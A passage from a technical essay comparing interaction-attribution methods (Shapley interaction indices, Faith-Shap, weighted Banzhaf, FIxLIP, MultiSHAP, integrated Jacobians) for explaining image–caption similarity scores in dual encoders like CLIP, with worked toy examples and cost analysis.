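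In real encoders, however, transformers mix information between tokens, and Moeller and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate vectors they explain are not strictly tied to the input at the same position. Dividing by the length of the embedding also makes patches of the same image interact with each other, and the baseline inputs add main effects. The score is approximately a sum of interactions between the image and the caption only if the scores of these uninformative baseline inputs are approximately zero, as Moeller and colleagues assume.

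The product form alone also does not show that these interactions vary much from word to word. If masking words hardly changed the text embedding, the score would depend almost entirely on the image, even with a dot product, and a single-token map would describe it well. The argument therefore shows that single-token explanations can miss the matching between words and regions, but how much they miss has to be measured for each model and caption.

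### Running a first-order method more than once

A first-order method can still help find the region that goes with "dog", either by computing a map for the caption "dog" alone or by comparing maps for the full caption with and without the word. Grad-ECLIP is fast enough to do this for every word. This may be enough for many purposes, such as finding out roughly where a model locates an object.

But these procedures no longer assign one number to each token. For "cat and dog" on the 7 × 7 grid, the three one-word maps contain 3 × 49 = 147 numbers, one for each patch–word pair, so the user has in effect built a pairwise explanation from first-order maps.

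In the first example, with one cat patch and the word "cat", the patch adds 7 points when the word is visible and 1 point when the word is hidden. The difference, 6, is their interaction. The one-word map alone would give the patch a score of 7, which combines the interaction with the patch's main effect, so the second map is needed to separate them even in this simple case.

The same comparison distinguishes the three cat–dog games. The table gives the Shapley values of the two patches when "dog" is always hidden and when it is always visible. In both cases, the players are the other three tokens.

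| Game | Cat patch, "dog" hidden | Cat patch, "dog" visible | Dog patch, "dog" hidden | Dog patch, "dog" visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Undiscriminating | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Making "dog" visible raises the dog patch's contribution by 1 in the matched game, the cat patch's contribution by 1 in the swapped game, and each patch's contribution by 1/2 in the undiscriminating game. These increases equal the interactions in the games' definitions.

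This is true in general. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes a property called the recursive axiom, which requires the interaction between $i$ and $j$ to equal the Shapley value of $i$ with $j$ always present minus its Shapley value with $j$ absent:

$$I_{ij} = \phi_i(j \text{ present}) - \phi_i(j \text{ absent})$$

The Shapley interaction index, an established pairwise extension of the Shapley value, satisfies this axiom. According to *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), it is the only interaction index that satisfies both this axiom and the usual ones. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses the relation to compute interactions in models built from decision trees. It runs a first-order Shapley method twice, once with feature $j$ fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent, and obtains the interactions from the difference. It then divides each interaction equally between the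 two features. Comparing maps with and without a word therefore measures interactions, so the success of that comparison supports scoring pairs.

Another problem is that the one-word caption is a different input. In "cat and dog", the encoder can use the other words when it processes "dog", and the final embedding depends on all three words. Deleting "cat and" removes that context and changes the position embedding of "dog" by moving it from third place to first. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that masking and position encodings could affect the score of an empty input, and they find that this score stays about constant across captions of different lengths. That result is reassuring about the baseline, but it does not show how losing context affects the remaining words.

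Context matters most when a word's meaning depends on its neighbours. One of Moeller and colleagues' example captions begins "A hot dog sitting on a table". A map for the caption "dog" would show the regions that the model matches to an animal rather than to the food. Splitting words into tokens can cause the same problem. In an example from their 2026 work, Baniecki and colleagues explain a caption in which "hydrant" is split into "hydr" and "ant", but "ant" as a caption on its own names an insect.

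Even if context had no effect, the numbers from one-word captions would not add up to the original score. Suppose the text embedding is the sum of two word vectors of equal length at right angles. The sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as either vector, and the cosine divides by this length. A match that contributes 10 points with a one-word caption therefore contributes only about 7 when both words are present.

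Masking one word in the full caption avoids most of these problems, since the remaining words keep their positions and most of their context. The result still depends on which other words are visible. Suppose the caption is "puppy dog" and either word is enough for the dog patch to add 1 point, but the patch adds nothing when both words are hidden. Masking either word alone doesn't change the patch's contribution because the other word is still visible, so both comparisons give zero. The interaction between "dog" and the patch is 0 when "puppy" is visible and 1 when it is hidden, and the Shapley interaction index averages these to 1/2. A reliable comparison therefore has to repeat the procedure with many combinations of visible words. The meta-attributions of Baniecki and colleagues do this to turn existing saliency methods into pairwise ones.

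## Measuring pairs by masking tokens

Comparing a patch's contribution with and without a word takes four values of the score: one with both tokens hidden, one with each visible alone, and one with both visible. If $S$ is the set of other tokens that are visible, the comparison for tokens $i$ and $j$ is the second difference

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \big[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\big] - \big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

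The interaction of 6 points in the first invented example is a second difference with $S$ empty. Its value is the same whichever token is added first, so the word changes the patch's contribution by as much as the patch changes the word's.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit this idea to the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who in 1972 averaged the second difference over all sets $S$ and called the result the "co-value" of two players. Current masking methods are variations on that average. They differ in how they weight each set $S$ and in whether they compute the average directly or obtain it from a regression.

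### Second differences in the cat–dog game

In the matched cat–dog game, the second difference for the cat patch and the word "cat" is (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1 with nothing else visible, and (2 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 1 with the dog patch and the word "dog" already visible. It is also 1 with only the dog patch or only the word "dog" already visible. For the cat patch and the word "dog", the second difference is (0 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 0 with nothing else visible, and (2 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 0 with the other two tokens visible.

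In the swapped game these values change places, and in the undiscriminating game every patch–word pair has a second difference of 1/2. Second differences therefore distinguish the three games, which Shapley values could not do, and each pair takes only four evaluations of the score. Pairs of patches and pairs of words have a second difference of 0 in all three games.

These games are unusually simple because the second difference never depends on $S$. In a real encoder it does depend on $S$, much as the interaction between "dog" and the patch depended on whether "puppy" was visible in the "puppy dog" example. A pair among 52 tokens has $2^{50}$ possible contexts $S$, about 1.1 quadrillion, and an interaction index is a rule for reducing the second differences across these contexts to one number.

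### Four rules for combining the contexts

The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as if it were a single player. It puts this fused player and the remaining tokens in random order, and takes the second difference at the set of tokens that come before the fused player. The average over all orders is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{1}{\binom{n-2}{|S|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

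*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives this index from linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and the recursive axiom described above. The index's single-token scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole gain over the blank input. Adding the pair scores counts part of the gain again, so the index does not satisfy efficiency.

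*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* gives up the recursive axiom to restore efficiency. It puts all the tokens in random order without fusing any, and takes the second difference at the set of tokens that come before both $i$ and $j$:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Each single token gets $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the change it makes to a blank input. To make the result unique, the paper adds an axiom that excludes from the single-token scores any gain that requires more than one token, so all of that gain goes to the pairs. One application, similar to matching words to image regions, is a model that answers questions about a passage of text. There, the index linked "percentage" in the question to "percent" in the passage. Earlier analyses had shown which question words the model used, but not what it matched them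 with.

The Shapley–Taylor index is weak because its single-token scores depend on only one context, the blank input. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) illustrates the problem with eleven people doing a job that needs at least two. Each worker adds 1 unit of output, and each pair of workers loses 0.1 units to friction. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each worker 0, because nobody can do the job alone, and must then give each pair +0.1 for the scores to sum to the team's output. The sign is wrong, since every pair on a larger team loses 0.1. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

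Faith-Shap, the alternative that Tsai and colleagues propose, gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.091. It extends the KernelSHAP regression by adding a term for every pair:

$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\beta_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}\beta_{ij}$$

The weights are the same as before, including the infinite weights on the blank and full inputs, so efficiency holds. Tsai and colleagues prove that this is the only index from such a regression that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. They also tested it on a sentiment classifier, using a film review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie". The words "Never" and "forgot" each scored negative, but their interaction was +0.818, the strongest in the text.

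Weighted Banzhaf interactions use the same pairwise formula with different weights. Each token is visible independently with probability $p$, and a mask counts in proportion to how likely it is to occur. Marichal and Mathonet prove that the resulting pair coefficient is the expected second difference:

$$I_{ij}(p) = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{\,n-2-|S|}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

They show that the index is linear, gives zero to any pair containing a token with no effect, and treats tokens symmetrically exactly when they all have the same $p$. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the fit need not be exact on the full input.

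Three of these four indices are averages of the fourth, $I_{ij}(p)$, over different values of $p$. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 equally. The Shapley–Taylor index uses the weight $2(1-p)$, which is largest for nearly blank inputs, and Faith-Shap uses $6p(1-p)$, which is largest for inputs that are about half visible. All four indices are equal if the second difference of a pair is the same in every context, as in the cat–dog games. They differ only when three or more tokens interact.

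The indices can even disagree on the sign of an interaction. Suppose the score is 1 whenever at least two of three tokens are visible. Marichal and Mathonet calculate that each pair then has an interaction of $1-2p$. When the third token is hidden, the score is 1 only if both tokens in the pair are visible, but when the third is visible, either one is enough. The weighted Banzhaf interaction is therefore +0.4 at $p = 0.3$ and −0.4 at $p = 0.7$. The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap both give 0, and the Shapley–Taylor index gives +1/3. All these values are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how the tokens interact.

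### A score that needs three tokens

In the earlier example with a patch and the words "white" and "bird", the score is 1 when all three tokens are visible and 0 otherwise. The second difference of any two tokens is therefore 1 if the third is visible and 0 if it is hidden. A pair's interaction is then the weight its index puts on contexts where the third token is visible.

This weight is 1/2 for the Shapley interaction index, because the third token comes before the fused pair in half of all orders. It is 1/3 for the Shapley–Taylor index, because the third token comes before both other tokens in a third of all orders. It is $p$ for the weighted Banzhaf interaction.

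Faith-Shap's values come from its regression. By symmetry, all three tokens have the same coefficient $s$ and all three pairs have the same coefficient $q$. The fit must be exact on the full input, so $3s + 3q = 1$. The masks with one visible token and those with two have equal weight, so the regression minimises $s^2 + (2s+q)^2$. Substituting $q = 1/3 - s$ gives $s^2 + (s+1/3)^2$, which is smallest at $s = -1/6$, so $q = 1/2$.

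The weighted Banzhaf fit has a constant of $p^3$, a coefficient of $-p^2$ for each token and a coefficient of $p$ for each pair. Its error on any mask is the product of three factors, one per token, each equal to $1-p$ if the token is visible and $-p$ if it is hidden. The fit therefore falls short by $(1-p)^3$ on the full input.

The table gives the scores and the values they predict for masks with zero to three visible tokens. The true values are 0, 0, 0 and 1.

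| Index | Each pair | Each token | None visible | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.5$ | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $p=0.7$ | 0.7 | −0.49 | 0.343 | −0.147 | 0.063 | 0.973 |

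In the first row, efficiency fails because the parts add up to 5/2 when the score is 1. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* describes such values as inflated. It suggests subtracting half of a token's interactions from its Shapley value to get a main effect, which here gives 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, the same as Faith-Shap. (For a model that also has a main effect of 1 per token and a three-way term of size $c$, the paper prints a corrected main effect of $1 - c/3$, but its own rule gives $1 - c/6$.) The agreement with Faith-Shap does not hold for larger groups. If the score needs four tokens, each pair gets 1/3 from the Shapley interaction index, 1/6 from Shapley–Taylor, 3/10 from Faith-Shap and $p^2$ from weighted Banzhaf.

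The two regression methods give every token a negative coefficient (third column), even though revealing a token never lowers the score in this game. These coefficients offset pair terms that are too large when only two tokens are visible. The same may have happened with the picture of the elephant and the white bird, where FIxLIP gave "bird" a negative main effect. If the model responds to the patch, "white" and "bird" as a group, "bird" can get a negative coefficient even if the word always helps. Among these indices, only Shapley–Taylor measures what a token does alone, but it predicts the scores of partly masked inputs less accurately. With two tokens visible, its error is 1/3, compared with 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 0.063 for weighted Banzhaf at $p = 0.7$.

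### FIxLIP as a regression

FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, applies the weighted Banzhaf fit to contrastive encoders. It describes the score of every masked input with a constant, one coefficient per token and one per pair, including pairs of two patches and pairs of two words. For "cat and dog" on the 7 × 7 grid, this makes 1 + 52 + 1,326 = 1,379 coefficients. The method chooses the ones that minimise

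$$\sum_{S\subseteq N} p^{|S|}(1-p)^{\,n-|S|}\,\big(v(S)-u(S)\big)^2$$

The weights in this sum are probabilities, so the sum is the expected squared error on a randomly drawn mask. FIxLIP can therefore use a sample of masks instead of evaluating all $2^{52}$. It draws masks in which each token is visible with probability $p$, computes the score for each one, and runs an ordinary least-squares regression. Likely masks appear more often in the sample, so the regression needs no further weights.

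The value of $p$ determines which inputs the explanation has to describe well. With 52 tokens, a mask leaves about 16 visible on average at $p = 0.3$, 26 at $p = 0.5$ and 36 at $p = 0.7$. All three words of "cat and dog" are visible in 2.7%, 12.5% and 34.3% of masks respectively. Baniecki and colleagues argue that sparse inputs are out of distribution because the images become unrecognisable and the captions ambiguous. Setting $p$ above 0.5 keeps more of the sample close to real pictures and sentences without extra computation.

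A higher $p$ also makes a pair's coefficient less precise, because a second difference needs cases in which both tokens are hidden. These make up 25% of masks at $p = 0.5$, 9% at $p = 0.7$ and only 1% at $p = 0.9$. For the same number of independent masks and the same residual error, the coefficient's variance is proportional to $1/[p(1-p)]^2$, so it is 1.4 times as large at 0.7 as at 0.5, and 7.7 times as large at 0.9.

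Interactions also explain less of the variance in the score when $p$ is high. Marichal and Mathonet show how to divide the variance of a game exactly among single tokens, pairs and larger groups. In the matched cat–dog game, single tokens explain two-thirds of the variance at $p = 0.5$ and 82% at $p = 0.7$, and pairs explain the rest. A first-order explanation can therefore look quite accurate on lightly masked inputs without showing which word goes with which animal.

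### Back to one score per token

A pairwise explanation contains a first-order one. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the weighted Banzhaf value of token $i$ in the fitted game is

$$\beta_i + p\sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}$$

which is the main effect plus $p$ times the sum of the token's interactions. The factor is $p$ because each partner is visible with that probability. In the decomposition of the Shapley value from the 2026 work of Baniecki and colleagues, the corresponding factor is 1/2, and the interactions are those of the Shapley–Taylor index.

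The conversion keeps everything that a direct first-order calculation would have found. According to Marichal and Mathonet, the best pairwise fit preserves the weighted Banzhaf value of every token in the original game and the interaction of every pair. FIxLIP users can therefore draw an ordinary saliency map from the same numbers.

The converted score also helps with misleading negative coefficients. In the three-token game, each token has a coefficient of $-p^2$ and two interactions of $p$, which gives $-p^2 + 2p^2 = p^2$. The positive result shows that revealing the token raises the score on average. If the word "bird" had a negative main effect but a positive converted score, removing it would usually lower the similarity.

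### Scoring every combination of masks

Running the encoders takes more compute than any other part of any masking method. FIxLIP avoids many of these runs because the image and text encoders work independently. It draws one set of image masks and another set of text masks, encodes each masked input once, and compares every image embedding with every text embedding. With $m_I$ image masks and $m_T$ text masks, $m_I + m_T$ encoder runs produce $m_I \times m_T$ scores.

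In their main experiments, Baniecki and colleagues set a budget of $2^{21}$ scores, about 2.1 million. By default, they use more masks for the input with more tokens. For a ten-word caption and 49 patches, they use 296 text masks and 7,096 image masks, so 7,392 encoder runs are enough for the whole budget.

This shortcut depends on the choice of weights. FIxLIP makes each token visible independently, so it can draw the image mask without knowing the text mask. Baniecki and colleagues write that it is unknown whether Shapley weights can be split into separate distributions for images and text, but a short argument shows that this is impossible. Suppose a weight depends only on the total number of visible tokens and is also the product of an image factor and a text factor. Then revealing one more token always multiplies the weight by the same number. The weights $p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|}$ have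 this property, with a ratio of $p/(1-p)$. The Shapley weights do not, because they fall towards the middle sizes and then rise again. Among weightings that depend only on size, the weighted Banzhaf family is therefore the only one that allows separate sampling.

The 2.1 million scores are not 2.1 million independent observations, however. If one image mask happens to hide the dog's head, this affects all 296 scores that use it. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the estimate of the squared error is still unbiased, and they bound its variance from both sides. At best, it is as precise as an estimate from $m_I \times m_T$ independent masks. At worst, its variance is

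$$\frac{m_I + m_T}{m_I\, m_T}$$

times that of a single mask. For the ten-word caption this is about 1/284, so the guarantee is only as good as 284 independent masks, fewer than the number of text masks. The true precision lies somewhere between these two very distant limits. The theorem also concerns the estimated error of a given explanation, not the accuracy of the fitted coefficients, so it cannot show how reliable any single patch–word interaction is. Repeating the calculation with new masks would be a more direct check.

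### The cost of a full explanation

For SigLIP-2 with a patch size of 32, sampling the two inputs separately made running the model more than 20 times faster than drawing complete masks one at a time. The whole procedure was only about 5 times faster, because generating masks and solving the regression also take time. Baniecki and colleagues had not optimised these steps and expect the gap to shrink. They also ran a version of FIxLIP with Shapley interactions, which cannot use separate sampling. In roughly the same running time, that version could evaluate $2^{17}$ scores (about 131,000), one-sixteenth as many as with separate sampling.

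Larger inputs create a different problem, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. A 14 × 14 grid and a 30-token caption together have 226 tokens and 25,425 pairs. With the single tokens and the constant included, the regression has 25,652 unknowns. FIxLIP offers two ways to reduce the number of unknowns.

One option is to estimate only the 5,880 patch–word interactions and leave out pairs within the image or within the caption. This is reasonable if the goal is to match words to regions. But when the sampled masks are few or correlated, the remaining coefficients can include some of the effect of the omitted pairs.

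The other starts with first-order scores, which are quick to compute. It keeps the 72 tokens with the largest absolute scores and estimates interactions only among those, which leaves 2,556 pairs. The default rule keeps 10 of the 30 text tokens and 62 of the 196 patches. The filter relies on the same scores whose limits are the reason for measuring pairs, so it can discard a token whose strong interactions cancel, as they do for every token in the game where correct pairs earn 1 and wrong pairs earn −1. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but a patch that matches one word and conflicts with another can easily score too low to be kept.

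FIxLIP also searches for the group of, say, seven tokens with the highest predicted similarity. If each token had only its own score, this would be the seven highest-scoring tokens. Interactions complicate the search because a token may raise the prediction only when certain others are present, and checking every group takes too long even for 52 tokens. The software instead starts from one token and repeatedly adds whichever token raises the prediction most. This greedy search can miss the best group, and covering every group size may take a few minutes for 226 tokens.

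### MultiSHAP's average over sampled sets

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) takes a more direct approach that doesn't use regression. It samples $K$ sets of visible tokens, computes the second difference for patch–word pairs, and averages the results to produce a table with one row per patch and one column per word. It fills hidden patches with zeros and replaces hidden words with a mask token. Unlike FIxLIP, it cannot predict the score of a masked input, because it does not estimate main effects or the interactions between two patches or between two words.

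The paper presents the result as the Shapley interaction index, but its printed algorithm computes the Banzhaf interaction, which is $I_{ij}(p)$ at $p = 0.5$. The algorithm draws each set uniformly from all subsets of the tokens and calculates the second difference for every patch and word that are both absent from the set, so each subset of the remaining tokens is equally likely. For Shapley weights, it would have to choose the number of visible tokens first, with each number equally likely, and then choose a set of that size.

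Elsewhere, Wang and Wang write that they stratify the sample by set size, which reduces the required $K$ by about 30%, but they also refer to $K$ permutations. Stratified sampling gives Shapley weights only if every size counts equally, and they do not specify this when describing the method. The formula also has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator compared with the standard index, while the estimator that follows it does not. The extra factor halves every interaction but leaves their relative sizes unchanged.

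The choice of weights matters more. With 49 patches and ten words, each pair has 57 other tokens. Under uniform sampling, about 97% of the sets contain between 21 and 36 of them, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives these sizes only 28% of the weight. If the algorithm works as printed, MultiSHAP and FIxLIP at $p = 0.5$ estimate the same quantity for each patch–word pair, apart from their different ways of hiding words. Comparing their results would then test the estimators rather than the difference between Shapley and Banzhaf interactions.

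The simple average uses its samples less efficiently. A uniformly drawn set leaves out both members of a given pair only a quarter of the time, so $K = 128$ yields about 32 second differences per pair and $K = 32$ about 8. Wang and Wang report stable estimates for $K$ from 32 to 128. On an Apple M2 Max laptop, one example took 17.5 seconds with $K = 32$ and 70 seconds with $K = 128$.

In a regression, by contrast, each score helps to estimate every coefficient. Tsai and colleagues measured the difference on film reviews with 15 words, for which they could calculate the exact answers. Faith-Shap, estimated by regression, needed 887 model evaluations to bring the average squared error below 0.001. The Shapley–Taylor index needed 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960, both estimated from random orders. On a table of bank customers with 17 features, the three indices needed 894, 7,368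 and 10,422 evaluations respectively. These differences reflect the use of regression more than the indices themselves, and KernelSHAP-IQ has since made regression available for the Shapley interaction index too. The regression in the test also penalised large coefficients, which helps when most interactions are close to zero.

When MultiSHAP explains CLIP, it could reuse stored embeddings, which is FIxLIP's other way to reduce computation. For 49 patches and ten words, each sampled set leaves about 122 patch–word pairs to test, and the published algorithm runs the model three times per pair. With stored embeddings, about 32 encoder runs per set would give the same scores. This doesn't work for models that mix image and text inside one network, such as the question-answering models that Wang and Wang also study. MultiSHAP and the slower version of FIxLIP, which draws complete masks, both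 work on these models without modification.

Wang and Wang summarise each table of interactions with a synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of all absolute values. They use it to separate predictions that rest mainly on positive interactions from those that rest mainly on negative ones. The ratio is more sensitive to estimation error than the individual heatmaps are. With a finite sample, a pair with no true interaction still gets a small positive or negative value. Over hundreds of such pairs, these errors add roughly equal amounts to the positive and negative totals, which pulls the ratio towards 0.5. A ratio near 0.5 could therefore come from a real balance of positive and negative interactions or from too few samples, and only a run with a larger $K$ would distinguish the two.

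## Measuring pairs from gradients and saliency maps

Masking methods estimate interactions by running the encoders on thousands of partly hidden inputs. Integrated Jacobians, the method of Moeller and colleagues, instead uses derivatives, which measure how much an encoder's output changes when one number in its input changes very slightly. Meta-attributions, which Baniecki and colleagues introduced in 2026, combine the two approaches. They measure how an existing first-order method's attributions change as other tokens are removed from the input.

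### From four scores to a table of pairs

Let $r_x$ be the baseline image and $r_t$ the baseline caption. The derivation starts from a second difference in which the whole image is one player and the whole caption is the other:

$$D = s(x,t) - s(r_x,t) - s(x,r_t) + s(r_x,r_t)$$

In the first invented example, $D$ is 24 − 17 − 16 + 15 = 6. The aim is to divide this number among the pairs of patches and words.

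The change in a function between two points equals the integral of its derivative along a path between them. Applying this rule once to the image and once to the caption gives

$$D = \sum_{i,j}\int_{r_t}^{t}\int_{r_x}^{x} \frac{\partial^2 s(u,w)}{\partial u_i\,\partial w_j}\,du_i\,dw_j$$

Here $i$ and $j$ index the coordinates of the image and the caption, and $u$ and $w$ are inputs between the baseline and the actual image and caption. The second derivative corresponds to a second difference with very small steps. It measures how a small change in caption coordinate $j$ alters the effect of image coordinate $i$.

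The next step relies on the two encoders being separate. If we count division by the embedding's length as the last step of each encoder, the score is $\sum_k f_k(u)\,g_k(w)$. Its second derivative is $\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u_i}\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial w_j}$, where the first factor depends only on the image and the second only on the caption. The double integral therefore splits into two single integrals, one per encoder. This would not work for a model that mixes image and text inside one network.

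Moeller and colleagues take the straight path $x(\alpha) = r_x + \alpha(x - r_x)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Each coordinate moves at a constant rate along this path, so the integral is the coordinate's total change multiplied by the average derivative:

$$J^x_{ki} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_k(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_k(x(n/N))}{\partial x_i}$$

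The matrix of all the derivatives of an encoder's outputs is called its Jacobian, and $J^x$ is the integrated Jacobian of the image encoder. The text encoder has its own, $J^t$. Multiplying them gives the contribution of each pair of coordinates:

$$A_{ij} = (x-r_x)_i\,\Big(\sum_k J^x_{ki}\,J^t_{kj}\Big)\,(t-r_t)_j$$

These contributions add up to $D$, apart from a numerical error that vanishes as the number of steps $N$ grows. Adding the contributions of all coordinates that belong to one patch and one word gives one score for that pair. A user can add the columns for a phrase to get a heatmap over the image, or add the rows for an image region to get scores for the words.

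The entry for a patch and a word is also the dot product $F\cdot G$ of two vectors. The patch's vector $F$ is the sum of $(x-r_x)_i J^x_{ki}$ over the patch's coordinates, and it is the patch's share of the change from the blank image's embedding to the actual one. $G$ is the corresponding vector for the word. Integrated Jacobians therefore reduce a real encoder to the simplified encoder discussed earlier, which adds one vector per patch and one per word. The patch vectors do not depend on the caption, so a user could compute them once and reuse them for any caption.

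Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that rotating both embeddings together leaves every cosine score unchanged, so single embedding coordinates have no intrinsic meaning. Because the table sums over $k$, a joint rotation leaves it unchanged too.

### Linear and nonlinear encoders

The table is easiest to check when both encoders are linear, with $f(x) = Ux$ and $g(t) = Vt$, and there is no division by length. With zero vectors as baselines, the score is

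$$s(x,t) = \sum_{i,j} x_i\,\Theta_{ij}\,t_j, \qquad \Theta = U^{\top}V$$

The derivatives of a linear encoder are the same everywhere, so a single integration step is enough. Each $A_{ij} = x_i\Theta_{ij}t_j$ then equals one term of the score. In the cat–dog games, let each coordinate be 1 if its token is visible and 0 otherwise. The matrix $\Theta$ then has 1s for the correct pairs in the matched game, 1s for the wrong pairs in the swapped game, and 1/2 everywhere in the undiscriminating game. Integrated Jacobians return these three matrices, as second differences do.

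Nonlinear encoders are harder because tokens of the same input can affect each other. In the earlier three-token example, the score is 1 only if a patch and the words "white" and "bird" are all visible. One such encoder pair is $f = x$ and $g = t_1t_2$, where $x$ stands for the patch and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the two words. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, both words equal $\alpha$, so the derivative of $g$ with respect to either word is $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 over the path. The table therefore gives 1/2 to the patch with "white" and 1/2 to the patch with "bird". The total is correct, but when only the patch and "white" are visible, the table predicts 1/2 and the actual score is 0.

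If the text encoder is $g = t_1t_2^2$ instead, every masked input has the same score as before, because squaring changes neither 0 nor 1. But the average derivatives and the two entries are now 1/3 and 2/3. Integrated Jacobians can therefore give different tables for two models that no masking method could distinguish. The difference comes from how the models behave between the baseline and the input, for instance on a vector halfway between a padding token and the word "bird". No real caption contains such vectors, although they can be used to learn something about the model's internal calculations.

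### Attribution to a late hidden layer

Moeller and colleagues apply the method to the second-last hidden representation of each encoder, using 50 steps, although the path could in principle start at the pixels and the word vectors. They run the baseline and the actual input up to that layer, interpolate between the two sets of hidden vectors, and differentiate only the rest of the network.

The main reason is the amount of computation required. The method first appeared for Siamese encoders, which use one network to embed both of the texts they compare. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) measured how far the table's sum was from the score. For the sentence encoder S-MPNet, 50 steps reduced the average error at layer 9 to 0.005. Layer 7 needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.002, and for earlier layers the error had not begun to converge after 2,500. An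 equally deep encoder based on RoBERTa had an average error of only about 0.01 even at the input, so the number of steps needed depends heavily on the model.

Using a late layer also reduces the computation at each step. Standard software computes a Jacobian with one backward pass, a run through the network in reverse, for each embedding coordinate. CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings have 512 coordinates, so 50 steps take 25,600 backward passes per encoder. This is practical if each pass covers only the last part of the network.

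The drawback is that a hidden vector no longer describes only its own patch or word. By the second-last layer, attention has mixed information between positions many times, so the vector at a patch of grass may carry information about the dog standing on it. A bright patch in the heatmap therefore shows where the relevant information was at that layer, which may not be where the relevant pixels are. FIxLIP hides patches of the input itself, so its numbers don't have this ambiguity.

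CLIP takes its image embedding from the class token, which has already gathered information from the patches by the second-last layer. The share of the score that passes through the class token's hidden vector at that layer is not attributed to any patch. A complete table needs a row for the class token, which a heatmap over the patches leaves out. Using the final output instead would make the omission worse, because the patches' own vectors no longer affect the embedding there.

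The choice of layer can even change an entry's sign, although the tables for all layers explain the same score. In S-MPNet, 38% of the entries were negative at layer 11, but about 95% were positive at the output. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence. The tables for hidden layers showed it lowering the similarity, but the table for the output did not.

The largest entries by magnitude may also be a poor summary of the whole table. Across 1,000 sentence pairs, the top 5% of entries added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues found that at least 78% of the entries were needed to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. Large positive and negative entries often offset each other, so showing only the strongest links can misrepresent the total.

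Memory is the other practical limit. For ViT-B/32 and a ten-word caption, the hidden layer has 49 × 768 image coordinates and 10 × 512 text coordinates, or about 193 million pairs. For ViT-B/16 and a 30-token caption, there are 2.3 billion pairs, which take about 9 gigabytes at four bytes each. Summing the coordinate pairs within each patch–token pair reduces these tables to 490 and 5,880 numbers. Software can avoid storing the large table by computing the patch and word vectors first and then multiplying them. But the image Jacobian for ViT-B/16 still has 77 million entries at each step, so processing all 50 steps at once would take about 15 gigabytes, much more than keeping a running average.

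### The dispute over main effects

Moeller and colleagues write that the predictions of dual encoders "only depend on feature interactions". FIxLIP, by contrast, gives every token a main effect. The disagreement is largely about what counts as an interaction, and rearranging the definition of $D$ shows where the two accounts differ:

$$s(x,t) = \sum_{i,j}A_{ij} + \big[s(x,r_t)-s(r_x,r_t)\big] + \big[s(r_x,t)-s(r_x,r_t)\big] + s(r_x,r_t)$$

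In the first invented example, this is 24 = 6 + 1 + 2 + 15. The 1 is the effect of revealing the image when the caption is blank, and the 2 is the effect of revealing the caption when the image is blank. Each is a product of two embeddings, but one of the embeddings belongs to a baseline, so both are main effects in the earlier sense.

Even a nearly linear model can have them. If each encoder adds a constant vector to its output, so that $f(x) = Ux + c$ and $g(t) = Vt + e$, the score becomes

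$$s(x,t) = (Ux)\cdot(Vt) + (Ux)\cdot e + c\cdot(Vt) + c\cdot e$$

Only the first term appears in the table when the baselines are zero. The second term depends on the image alone and the third on the caption alone.

The table adds up to the full score only if the three baseline scores are zero, as Moeller and colleagues assume. This is a strong assumption for CLIP. Even images that only hint at a concept mostly score above 0.20 against its name, so there is little reason to expect a black image to score zero against a caption. Measuring the baseline scores takes almost no computation and shows how much of a given score the table leaves out.

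The 2023 version of the method made these scores exactly zero by changing the model. Möller and colleagues subtracted the baseline's embedding from every embedding, so that the baseline's embedding became the zero vector. They also replaced the cosine with the dot product, because a zero vector has no direction. These changes redefine the score as $(f(x)-f(r_x))\cdot(g(t)-g(r_t))$, which is $D$ written as a product, but do not add main effects to the table.

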